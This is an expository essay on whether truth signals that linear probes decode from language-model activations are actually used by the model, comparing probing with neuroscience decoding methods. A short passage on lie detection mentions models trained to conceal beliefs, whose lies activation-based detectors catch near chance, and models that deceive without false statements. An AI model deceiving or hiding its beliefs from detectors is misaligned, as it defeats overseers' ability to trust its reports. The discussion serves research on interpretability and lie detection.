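# Why a truth signal that can be decoded from a network may not be causally used

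## What it means to decode a truth signal and what it means for a network to use it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. It does this through many layers of arithmetic, and researchers can inspect the intermediate results. A very simple classifier can often tell from those results whether the text makes a true statement. Whether the network itself uses this truth signal is a separate question and harder to answer. Neuroscientists have long faced the same difficulty with brain activity that predicts what an animal will decide.

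In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran true and false sentences of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]" through Meta's LLaMA-2 models and recorded each model's internal state at the final full stop. In the larger models, the states for true sentences were separate from those for false ones, and a classifier trained only on comparisons between numbers ("x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y") could tell true from false translations of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy.

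So the internal state carries information that correlates with truth, but this does not show that the model uses the information when it writes. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this gap to the procedure. Developers first train the network on its own task, and researchers then train the classifier separately on frozen copies of the network's states. A high classifier score shows what information the states contain. Because the second step does not involve the network's own task, the score is not evidence about which parts of its state the network relies on.

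The classifier may also have detected something other than truth. For the city sentences, truth correlates strongly (0.85) with the probability the model assigns to the text, and Marks and Tegmark needed negated sentences, where the correlation reverses, to distinguish the two. They acknowledge that their data cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". Even if the signal does represent truth, we would still not know whether the network uses it.

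### Activations, directions and probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of a common tokeniser that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "bat" can lose its animal associations if "baseball" came before it. A small feed-forward network then works on each token's vector separately. Both steps add their results to the vector they started from:

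*x*ₗ₊₁ = *x*ₗ + *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ

Here *x*ₗ is the vector entering layer *l*, and *a*ₗ and *m*ₗ are the vectors that attention and the feed-forward network add to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is called an activation.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, stress that the prediction depends only on this one vector. Information at an earlier layer or token can influence the next word only if it reaches that vector, and an activation in a middle layer may hold a good deal of information that never does.

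Since an activation is a list of numbers, it is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change across the entries. A truth direction is one along which true and false statements separate. The usual tool for finding one is a linear probe, which in the notation of *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) computes

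P(true | *x*) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

The probe multiplies each entry of the activation *x* by a weight from the list *w*, sums the products and adds a constant *b*. The function σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until statements labelled true score high and those labelled false score low, and leaves the language model unchanged. Suppose activations had only two entries and training arrived at *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = 0. The activation (3, 1) would give 2×3 − 1×1 = 5, so the probe would classify the statement as true, while (1, 4) would give −2 and be classified as false. Whether any later layer of the model computes a similar sum depends on the model's own weights, which are not examined when the probe is trained.

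Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", often just AUC), which is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can have a high AUROC even with a useless cut-off between "true" and "false".

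### Decoding in neuroscience

Neuroscientists record the firing of neurons with electrodes, or activity across larger patches of brain with scanners, and train decoders on the measurements. The simplest decoder has the same form as a linear probe. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe one that takes a weighted sum of the measured responses and applies a threshold to tell whether the subject saw a cat or a dog. If it succeeds on new data, we can conclude only that the region contains information about the picture. Two particular photographs also evoke different patterns in the retina, and a decoder could tell them apart there, before any part of the visual system has sorted cats from dogs.

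A decoder can also predict the animal's choice. However, a neuron that follows the stimulus will predict the choice whenever the choice also follows the stimulus. Experimenters rule this out by holding the stimulus fixed. In *Defining the V5/MT neuronal pool for perceptual decisions*, monkeys reported which way a cylinder was rotating, and on some trials the picture was ambiguous, so the same image led to opposite answers on different occasions. Choice probability measures how well one neuron's firing predicts the answer on such trials. It is AUROC with the monkey's choice in place of the true label. A value of 0.5 means that firing and choice are unrelated, and a value near 1 means that the neuron nearly always fires more when the monkey picks the direction the neuron prefers.

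*A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* defines choice probability in terms of an "external observer", the scientist, who knows how the neuron's activity is distributed for each outcome. The calculation doesn't require that another part of the brain reads the neuron, or that the neuron influences the choice rather than the other way round. In *Modulation of neural responses in inferotemporal cortex*, monkeys classified ambiguous photographs. In sessions where the monkey favoured one answer, some neurons had a choice probability slightly above chance (0.54 on average) before the photograph appeared. This pattern was better explained by the monkey's bias affecting the neurons than by the neurons driving the choice.

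Training a truth probe corresponds to decoding the stimulus, since the probe's label is a fact about the world. A probe that predicts the model's own answer is closer to choice probability. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained both kinds of probe on the same activations and found that the two diverged. In both models they examined closely, the probe for the correct answer was right about 20 percentage points more often than the model itself on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

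### Decodable, used, epiphenomenal

A signal is decodable if a classifier outside the network can recover it from the network's activity. It is causally used if the network's later processing depends on it, so that changing the signal alone would change the behaviour in question. A decodable signal that has no effect on that behaviour is epiphenomenal.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas count a pattern of neural activity as representing something only if it serves to convey that information to downstream regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. They also explain why linear decoding is tempting evidence of use. If a weighted sum recovers the information, then a single downstream neuron with enough of the right inputs could recover it too. The information would therefore be easy for the system to use, which is some reason to expect that it does, but the necessary connections may not exist.

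Each of these definitions mentions a behaviour because a signal can be causally used for one behaviour and epiphenomenal for another. The needle of a car's fuel gauge predicts when the engine will stop, but it is epiphenomenal for the engine, since pushing the needle with a finger does nothing to the engine. The needle is causally used in the driver's decision to stop for petrol, so pushing it would change where the car goes.

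A language model could use a truth signal for one purpose and not for another. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) argues that telling truth from falsehood may help a model predict words, much as an investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies. The paper treats this as a live hypothesis to be tested by experiment, in reply to critics who hold that a system that only predicts words can have no concern with truth. If the hypothesis is right, a model partway through a document full of false claims might register that they are false, infer that the document is satire or a careless forum post, and adjust its predictions. The model would then be using the truth signal to predict text, but it might not use the same signal when a user asks it a direct question, since its answer might come from learned habits of question-answering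 that don't depend on the signal.

Whether a network uses a truth signal can depend on whether we measure the answer it gives or the probability it assigns to that answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. It answered YES every time, although half the conclusions were invalid and a probe could distinguish valid from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96. The model's logit for YES was always higher than its logit for NO, but the gap was larger for valid conclusions (AUROC 0.89). Information about validity was therefore changing the probability of the answer without changing the answer itself.

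The philosopher Jacqueline Harding makes her criterion of use relative to a task, so a system must use the information its activations carry to perform that task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to tasks makes claims about what a model represents less general, and so less able to explain behaviour across tasks. This is a fair objection to a theory of representation, but someone who wants to know whether a truth signal governs a model's answers needs to test the narrower claim, and evidence from another task is a poor substitute.

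### Necessity and sufficiency

To say that a network uses a truth signal is to make a claim about what would happen if the signal were different, so recording the network's activity cannot establish it alone. Testing the claim requires changing the signal and observing the behaviour. A signal is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if adding the signal, with everything else unchanged, produces the behaviour.

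Researchers can test whether a behaviour depends on a signal by silencing it, which means inactivating a brain area or ablating a direction in a model's activations. They can test whether the signal can produce the behaviour by stimulating it, using weak current in a brain or an added vector in a model.

Decoding a signal does not show whether it will pass either kind of test. Neuroscientists have silenced parietal areas whose activity predicted monkeys' decisions and found the decisions largely unchanged, while Marks and Tegmark got models to label false statements as true by adding a truth direction. The two kinds of test can also give different results. If a network keeps two copies of a signal and either is enough to produce the answer, removing one changes nothing, even though the answer depends on the pair. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in language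 models, accepts that an experimenter would have to remove every substrate of a concept at once to show necessity.

### Beliefs and lies

Much of the interest in truth probes comes from the hope that they can show what a model believes, especially when its words don't make this clear. Herrmann and Levinstein compare using a probe to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. They require a belief-like representation to be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. They include use because beliefs are supposed to guide action. They imagine a model that interviews job candidates and gives sensible reasons for its recommendations, when it is actually basing them on race or gender. To catch this, an auditor needs to know which internal states produced the recommendation, and a list of everything decodable from the activations would not help much.

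Treating an unused signal as a belief can even lead researchers to attribute the wrong beliefs to a model. In Levinstein and Herrmann's example, a forecaster makes excellent predictions about share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong about them. The predictions depend only on the uncle's advice, but the uncle does not believe them or trade on them. Similarly, a probe may be accurate and depend entirely on a model's states without showing what the model acts on.

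Whether a network uses a truth signal matters for lie detection because lying depends on what the speaker believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. (This definition leaves out part of what people worry about, since some models can deceive reliably without saying anything false, as *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows.) A truth signal with no influence on the model's answers could still flag false statements, but it would be weak evidence that the model had lied, because the model may have been repeating a trained phrase without using the signal.

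How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors will be one auditing tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. A correlate of lying is enough for the weak hope as long as the correlation lasts, but not for the strong hope, which current detectors are far from meeting. In their tests, detectors that used activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81–0.85 on models prompted to lie, but 0.50–0.65 on models trained to conceal a belief (chance is 0.5).

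## Theory: how a signal can be decodable and have no effect

A probe can sometimes read truth from a network's activations and give a score that also predicts the network's answers. Several causal structures could produce this result, and in some of them, deleting the signal would not change the answers at all. Neuroscientists identified some of these structures while trying to explain choice probabilities. Others come from the design of transformers or from the probe itself.

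### Wirings that leave a signal unused

Two units may receive the same input while the network's answer depends on only one of them. Because their activity rises and falls together, an observer could predict the answer from either unit, but silencing the unused one would not change the answer. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* describes a variant in which only neuron A receives an outside signal, and neurons B and C pick it up through their connections to A. All three then have measurable choice probabilities. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* explains that such activity is hard to interpret because the recorded neurons may drive the choice or merely correlate with other neurons that do. Similarly, when a user asks a language model whether Paris is in France, one stored memory might produce both a truth signal and the answer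 "Yes", with no path from the signal to the answer.

The signal may also result from a decision that the network has already made. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* describes how researchers first took choice probabilities as a sign that noise in sensory neurons influences the decision, but more recent results suggest that the brain sends the outcome of the decision back to those neurons. The study found signs of both in one monkey. The time course of the choice signal was consistent with an early contribution to the decision in visual area V2, but suggested feedback in V1, an earlier stage of visual processing. In *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented*, Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017) found parietal neurons whose apparent sensitivity to the stimulus mostly reflected the animal's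 choice.

There is some evidence against a large role for feedback. Monkeys' decisions depend partly on their previous choices, so if the brain feeds the decision back to sensory neurons, the feedback should also carry the influence of past choices. *Can Serial Dependencies in Choices and Neural Activity Explain Choice Probabilities?* found no appreciable influence of past choices on choice probabilities. Feedback may therefore be negligible, although other experiments suggest that it accounts for nearly all of choice probability in a similar task. Alternatively, past choices may affect the decision by a separate route, and the feedback may not carry their influence.

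A transformer has no connections from later layers back to earlier ones, so a signal at layer 10 cannot result from what layer 30 computes for the same token. A signal can still result from the model's answer without helping to produce it, in two ways. First, each word the model writes becomes part of its input, so a probe applied after the model has written "Yes" can recover the answer from that word. Second, if the answer is already settled by layer 15, later layers may contain further traces of the answer that play no part in producing it.

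The residual stream allows for a third kind of unused signal. Because it is a running total, a vector that layer 5 adds to it stays there until some later layer adds its opposite. Later layers read the stream by multiplying it by matrices of weights. If *d* is the direction that carries truth, and *Md* = 0 for every such matrix *M*, no later layer receives the signal directly. A layer that computes 3 times the first entry plus 0 times the second, for example, is unaffected by a second entry that tracks truth perfectly. A probe trained on the stream has no such restriction and would give the second entry a large weight. (In practice the isolation is not quite complete, because transformers rescale the stream according to its overall length before reading it, and every entry contributes to the length.)

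Finally, the probe may compute the property itself. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two recording channels. The first contains the signal of interest plus a strong disturbance such as the heartbeat (*x*₁ = *s* + *d*), and the second contains only the disturbance (*x*₂ = *d*). A classifier that subtracts the second channel from the first recovers *s* exactly. The system that produced the recordings may never perform that subtraction, in which case the clean signal exists only in the classifier's output.

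A nonlinear probe could compare a sentence's subject with its attribute by itself, but a linear probe has limited power to do so, which is a good reason to prefer one. Suppose an activation stores the subject and the attribute separately, without comparing them. A linear probe's score is then the sum of a part for the subject and a part for the attribute. Take the true pairs France–Paris and Italy–Rome and the false pairs France–Rome and Italy–Paris. The two true pairs contain the same four parts as the two false ones, so their scores have the same total, and no threshold can have both true pairs above it and both false pairs below. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument in a proof. So if a linear probe succeeds on material balanced in this way, the network has already compared the subject with the attribute, or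 has computed something that correlates with the comparison. The result could still be a copy that the rest of the network doesn't use.

### The choice-correlation formula

Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, give a formula that shows how far a unit's correlation with behaviour can diverge from its influence. They treat the brain as a linear reader. Each neuron *k* has a response *r*ₖ, and the brain multiplies each response by a weight *w*ₖ and adds the results to get its estimate of the stimulus. The choice correlation *C*ₖ is the correlation between neuron *k*'s response and this estimate over many presentations of the same stimulus:

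*C*ₖ = (Σ*w*)ₖ / (*σ*ₖ √(*w*ᵀΣ*w*))

Here Σ is the noise covariance matrix, which records how the neurons' responses vary together while the stimulus stays fixed, and *σ*ₖ is the standard deviation of neuron *k*'s response. The numerator is the covariance between neuron *k* and the estimate. It is the sum of neuron *k*'s covariances with every neuron, including itself, each multiplied by the weight the brain gives that neuron. The denominator is the standard deviation of neuron *k* times that of the estimate. A neuron's own weight appears in only one of the many terms in the sum, and the other terms can be large even when that weight is zero.

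In a simple example, two units each have variance 1, and their noise has a correlation of 0.8. The brain reads only the first, so *w* = (1, 0). Then Σ*w* = (1, 0.8) and *w*ᵀΣ*w* = 1, which gives choice correlations of 1 for the first unit and 0.8 for the second. By the approximate conversion that Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues use, *C* ≈ (π/√2)(CP − ½), the second unit would have a choice probability (CP) of about 0.86, even though silencing it would not change any decisions.

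A unit can also have no choice correlation even though the brain uses it. Suppose the brain reads the same two units with weights *w* = (1, −0.8). Then Σ*w* = (0.36, 0), and the estimate has a standard deviation of √0.36 = 0.6. The first unit has a choice correlation of 0.6 and the second has none, although its weight is almost as large as the first unit's. An experimenter who used choice correlations to find the units that matter would discard the second unit here, but would have kept it in the first example, where it has no effect.

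If the stimulus affects only the first unit, these weights are the best the brain could use, because the second unit carries much of the first unit's noise and so allows the brain to subtract it. When a brain reads its neurons optimally, the formula reduces to *C*ₖ = *ϑ*/*ϑ*ₖ. Here *ϑ* is the animal's discrimination threshold, the difference in the stimulus that it can judge correctly 68% of the time, and *ϑ*ₖ is the threshold an observer could achieve from neuron *k* alone. In the example, the thresholds are 0.6 for the animal and 1 for the first unit, which gives the 0.6 found above. The weights no longer appear in the formula, so under optimal reading a neuron's choice correlation depends on how informative the neuron is by itself, and a neuron that only cancels noise has a choice correlation of zero.

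A unit that merely echoes the animal's estimate can produce the same pattern. Suppose the unit receives only the finished estimate plus independent noise, each with variance 1. The unit's variance is then 2, and its correlation with the estimate is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Its threshold is √2 and the animal's is 1, so the ratio of the animal's threshold to the unit's is also 0.71. The unit therefore satisfies the equation for optimal reading although nothing reads it. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues make the general point that extra noise weakens a fed-back unit's sensitivity to the stimulus and its choice correlation by equal amounts. *Task-induced neural covariability as a signature of approximate Bayesian learning and inference* reaches a similar result from a theory in which the brain sends its current beliefs back to sensory areas. Both that theory and the theory of optimal reading predict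 that a neuron's choice probability will exceed 0.5 by an amount proportional to its sensitivity, so finding this relationship in recordings is no reason to prefer one theory to the other.

In principle, a researcher could solve the formula for the weights *w*, up to a scale factor, by multiplying each neuron's choice correlation by its standard deviation and then applying the inverse of Σ. But this requires the covariance between every pair of relevant neurons. A hundred neurons have 4,950 pairs, and the relevant neurons may lie in several brain areas that nobody has recorded at the same time. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating one overall weight per area and also using the results of silencing experiments. They apply this approach to two areas of monkey cortex where recording and silencing had seemed to give conflicting results.

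Researchers can record every unit in a language model, but the formula assumes that the choice depends on a single weighted sum of those units. A transformer has many nonlinear steps between a middle layer and its answer, so no single list of weights describes how that layer affects the answer for every input.

### Filters and patterns

The calculation so far has been about the brain's own weights. A probe has weights too, and researchers are often tempted to treat them as a map of where a signal is. Haufe and colleagues showed that this is a mistake. They distinguish the filter, which is the list of weights that extracts a signal from the data, from the activation pattern, which is how strongly the signal appears in each channel. The pattern belongs to a forward model, which describes how the signal generates the data, and the filter belongs to a backward model, which recovers the signal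 from the data:

forward: *x* = *a s* + *ε*    backward: *ŝ* = *w*ᵀ*x*

Here *a* is the pattern, *s* the signal, *ε* the noise, *w* the filter and *ŝ* the estimate of the signal. A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress the noise. If it only had to amplify the signal, it would equal the pattern. Suppressing the noise shifts it away from the pattern, towards a direction in which the strongest noise cancels out.

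Suppose a probe reads the two correlated units from the earlier example. True statements raise the first entry of the activation by 1 on average and leave the second unchanged, so the mean difference is Δ*μ* = (1, 0). Within each class, both entries have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. A probe that uses only the first entry separates the classes by 1 standard deviation. The best linear probe uses the discriminant direction, Σ⁻¹Δ*μ*, which is proportional to (1, −0.8). With these weights, the class means are still 1 apart, but the standard deviation within each class falls to 0.6, so the separation rises to 1/0.6, or about 1.67 standard deviations. If the activations are normally distributed, the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.88.

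On average, the second entry is unrelated to truth, yet it receives a weight of −0.8. Haufe and colleagues constructed a similar example with simulated brain recordings, in which the channel without the signal received twice the weight of the channel that carried it. Using both channels raised the correlation between the classifier's output and the correct label from 0.83 to 0.92.

To recover the pattern, one multiplies the filter by the covariance matrix. In the example,

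Σ*w* = (1 − 0.8 × 0.8, 0.8 − 0.8) = (0.36, 0)

which is proportional to the mean difference (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues prove that for a single signal the pattern is always proportional to Σ*w*, where Σ is the covariance of all the data. The example used the covariance within each class, but this makes no difference to the direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, carry out the derivation for language-model activations, and with either covariance the discriminant direction maps back to the mean difference. Filter and pattern coincide when the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variances, and the channels of real recordings are almost never uncorrelated.

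The product Σ*w* is also the numerator of the choice-correlation formula. In the brain, *w* holds the weights of the animal's own readout, and Σ*w* gives each neuron's covariance with the animal's estimate. For a probe, *w* holds the weights the researcher fitted, and Σ*w* gives each entry's covariance with the probe's score. Choice correlations are therefore an activation pattern for the animal's own readout and, like any other pattern, show where a signal appears but not where the system reads it.

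Haufe and colleagues suggest that, in extreme cases, a surgeon could use interpretable methods to decide where to cut without damaging a function. Patterns are safer than filters for this purpose, because a surgeon who relied on filter weights might spare tissue unrelated to the function and remove tissue involved in it. But a pattern would not be enough either. The unread unit with a choice correlation of 0.8 has a large entry in the pattern, and removing it would not damage the function.

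Researchers sometimes want to check whether later layers read a truth direction by comparing it with those layers' weights. This comparison is unreliable because filters differ from patterns. Suppose a later layer reads only the second entry, with weights (0, 1). The cosine similarity between these weights and the probe is −0.62, which suggests substantial overlap (at 1 or −1, they would lie along the same line). Yet the second entry has no relationship with truth on average, so the layer gains no information about truth from it. The choice of direction also matters for interventions. Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction that best detects truthfulness is not the one that best steers a model towards it.

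### Why a network might use a truth signal

None of this makes it unlikely that a model uses its truth signal. If telling truth from falsehood helps a model predict words, as Levinstein and Herrmann suggest, then training to reduce prediction error would favour producing a truth signal and connecting it to the output. Ravfogel and colleagues worked out a case of this in a transformer small enough to analyse completely. They start from the "truth co-occurrence hypothesis", that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a writer who has called the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat.

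Their evidence from real text is thin. Annotators had labelled events in 2,913 news articles as certainly having happened or certainly not having happened. About 2.1% of the events had the second label, and two events from the same article both had it about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so a correct report that a strike did not take place would get the second label. The result may therefore show that negated events cluster together, rather than that false statements do.

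The training data for the small model satisfy the hypothesis by design. Each example has four tokens, *x y x′ y′*, where *x* and *x′* are subjects and *y* and *y′* are attributes, as in "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability *ρ* both attributes are correct, and otherwise the data generator draws both at random. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores whether the first one was stated correctly must make the same bet on *y′* every time, with a probability of about *ρ* on the correct attribute. A model that checks the first fact can bet everything on the correct attribute after a true pair and spread its bet evenly after a false one. When the number of possible attributes is very large, the average saving in prediction loss is

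H₂(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log(1 − *ρ*)

which, with logarithms to base 2, is one bit at *ρ* = 0.5, about 0.08 bits at *ρ* = 0.99, and zero at *ρ* = 1.

The model that Ravfogel and colleagues analyse has a single layer, which pays equal attention to every token so far, divides the resulting vector by its length, and converts it into logits. During training, the attention step learns to treat subjects and attributes in opposite ways. For a subject it adds the output vector of the correct attribute and subtracts the subject's own input vector. For an attribute it adds the input vector of the subject to which the attribute belongs and subtracts the attribute's own output vector. With *e* for input vectors, *u* for output vectors and *g*(*x*) for the correct attribute of *x*, the first two tokens together contribute

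*ζ* = −*α*₁*e*(*x*) + *α*₂*e*(*g*⁻¹(*y*)) + *β*₁*u*(*g*(*x*)) − *β*₂*u*(*y*)

where the four coefficients are positive. Set them all to 1 for simplicity. After "France, Paris", France contributes +Paris − France and Paris contributes +France − Paris, so everything cancels. After "France, Rome", the sum is +Paris − France + Italy − Rome, in which nothing cancels and the squared length is 4. In general, the squared length is greater after a false pair by 2*α*₁*α*₂ + 2*β*₁*β*₂.

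Dividing the vector by its length turns this difference into a change in confidence. When the model reaches "Churchill's nationality", its vector also contains a component for "British". After a true pair, the vector is short, so the "British" component stays large after the division and the model predicts "British" with confidence. After a false pair, the vector is longer, so the division leaves every component smaller. The leftover "Paris" component is also as large as the "British" one, so the model does not clearly favour either.

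The same division makes truth linearly decodable. Before the division, a linear probe fails because true and false pairs contain the same parts. Every vector also includes a position marker, which has the same size in all of them before the division. Afterward, the marker is larger for true pairs, because their vectors were shorter. Ravfogel and colleagues use this marker in their proof as the direction that separates true from false. But the model gives the marker zero weight when it computes the logits, so deleting it after the division would not change any prediction. The model does use truth, through the scale of the vector's other components.

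With equal attention to all tokens, truth is also decodable at *y*, where the model has no use for it. The next token is a random subject, which the truth of the first pair does not help predict. According to the paper, the signal is relevant to behaviour only at *x′*. However, when a larger version with three layers and trainable attention was trained five times, four of the runs produced a model that computes truth at *y* and then copies it to *x′*, where it influences the prediction. A probe at *y* could therefore succeed whether or not the model uses the signal there.

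The presence of a truth signal also does not prove that training produced it because it was useful. If attention is fixed, the same structure appears even at *ρ* = 1, when the model sees only true pairs and would gain nothing by checking them. In that case, the signal is a by-product of memorising facts in a network that normalises its vectors. When Ravfogel and colleagues also allowed attention to change, the signal did not appear at *ρ* = 1, because the model learned to attend only to the current token. It still appeared at *ρ* = 0.999, but later in training.

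The timing in the fully trained models fits the idea that the signal is useful. With 512 subjects, 512 attributes and *ρ* = 0.99, a one-layer model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. At that stage, it predicted the correct attribute with near certainty even after a false pair. Truth abruptly became linearly decodable at around 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the model's confidence in the correct attribute after false pairs began to fall. Small transformers trained on paired sentences in ordinary English went through similar stages.

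Large models show some of the same behaviour, but perhaps for different reasons. Llama-3-8B gave the correct final word of a factual sentence a probability about 4.5 times lower when the two sentences before it were false than when they were true. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a probe on Pythia-6.9B, whose training checkpoints are public, to tell whether the preceding sentences were true. The probe's AUROC rose from about chance early in training to 0.83 at the end. Over the same period, false context made the model increasingly uncertain about the next fact. The truth signal in Pythia builds up gradually over many layers, and they found no evidence that normalisation was responsible for it. The small model therefore gives a reason to expect large models to use truth signals, but it probably does not describe how they do so.

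This theory supports a specific behaviour, in which the model uses the truth of one statement to adjust how confidently it predicts the next, imitating the reliability of the text so far. This can make the model less truthful, because after a false statement the signal lowers the probability of a correct one. The signal also cannot influence the statement it describes, because the model can compare "France" with "Rome" only once "Rome" is in the text, and in a transformer nothing computed at one token can affect an earlier one. A truth signal at the end of a model's own false sentence could still change what the model writes next.

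## The criteria neuroscientists apply before saying the brain uses a signal

Neuroscientists have often moved directly from decoding a signal to claims about what a brain area represents, even though a decodable signal can go unused in many ways. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call this inference the decoder's dictum, the claim that if a classifier can decode information from patterns of neural activity, that is strong evidence about what the patterns represent. Like Kriegeskorte and Douglas, they count a state as representing something only if the system uses the information it carries. They argue that the dictum, which therefore treats decoding as strong evidence of use, is false.

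### Why decoding is a poor guide

Defenders of the dictum argue that a downstream neuron could take the same kind of weighted sum as a linear classifier, a point Kriegeskorte and Douglas also make, so the classifier can stand in for the neurons that read the signal. Researchers who accept this argument already distrust nonlinear classifiers, which can extract information that the brain could not. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too. A classifier will use any difference between the conditions that improves its score, and researchers rarely know which difference it found.

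Their main example is V1, where neurons respond to the orientation of lines. Neurons that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns, and brain scanners measure activity in blocks of tissue, called voxels, that seem too coarse to separate the columns. Yet linear classifiers can decode from a scan which orientation a person is looking at. They may be using small imbalances in how the voxels sample the columns, a bias in V1's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the picture. So even in an area that certainly represents orientation, the classifier may rely on information the brain doesn't use.

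Comparing decoding accuracy between areas can also mislead. In one experiment, classifiers decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT, although V5/MT is the area specialised for motion. A classifier can also fail to decode information that an area contains. In another experiment, a classifier applied to scans of certain face-sensitive areas in monkeys could not decode which face the animal was seeing, although recordings from single neurons there contained a strong signal for identity.

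Part of this problem applies only to brain scans, since a researcher who probes a language model has the exact activations. But a probe, like a decoder trained on brain scans, uses any difference that helps it separate its training examples, so one trained on true and false sentences may detect how probable the text is rather than whether it is true.

Decoding is stronger evidence that the brain uses a signal when the decoded information also predicts behaviour. Ritchie and colleagues describe an experiment in which people in a scanner judged the category of shapes. A classifier could decode the category both from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital cortex, a later area. In the early areas it succeeded whether or not the person answered correctly, but in the later area it succeeded only on correct trials, which suggests that the answers depended on that area. Ritchie and colleagues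 still don't consider such a link sufficient, because an area may hold information that correlates with what the brain uses, but in a format that no later area can read without further processing.

To fix this, they add a psychological model of how people turn the information into behaviour. If the brain reads the activity as the model assumes, the arrangement of activity patterns should predict details of behaviour, such as which pictures people judge to be similar or how long they take to classify each one.

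### Predicting reaction times

Ritchie and Carlson describe a test for whether the brain uses a decoded signal in *Neural Decoding and "Inner" Psychophysics* (2016). A linear classifier draws a boundary between patterns of brain activity, such as those for animate and inanimate objects. If the brain sorts objects using a similar boundary, people should respond more slowly when a pattern is close to it, because the evidence is weaker, than when it is far away.

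Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) applied this test throughout the visual brain in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*. They used scans from two experiments, each with 15 people, who viewed pictures of objects while doing an unrelated task. One experiment used 92 pictures and the other 118. For every small cluster of voxels, they trained a linear classifier to sort the pictures into two categories and measured its accuracy on scans not used in training. They also tested whether each picture's distance from the classifier's boundary predicted how quickly people classified it. The reaction times came from a different group, with 50 people sorting the pictures online for each pair of categories.

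The classifiers succeeded somewhere in the brain for five of the eight comparisons:

| Categories | Voxels where the category was decodable | Voxels where distance predicted reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate (first experiment) | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Animate or inanimate (second experiment) | 8,824 | 2,015 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 for faces, 0 for bodies |
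| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 for either |
| Food or not food | 1,092 | 0 for food, 154 for not food |

Faces and bodies gave the highest peak accuracy of any comparison (84%), but distance predicted reaction time in very few voxels. For animate objects, the relationship was strongest towards the front of the ventral temporal cortex, at the later end of the object-recognition pathway. The share of voxels that passed the test rose from early to later areas along this pathway.

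The test can miss information that the brain uses. People could sort humans from animals, so their brains must have used some information about the difference, yet no voxel passed the test. It can also pick up the wrong property. Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Using neural distance to predict reaction time*, pointed out that earlier studies had not controlled for shape, which tends to differ between animate and inanimate objects. When they varied shape and animacy independently, distance still correlated with reaction time.

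Even a clean positive result is not evidence of causation. Grootswagers and colleagues conclude only that the information is "suitably formatted" for the brain to read, and they state that this does not imply a causal link. A unit that nothing reads would pass the test if its activity closely followed that of a unit the brain does read.

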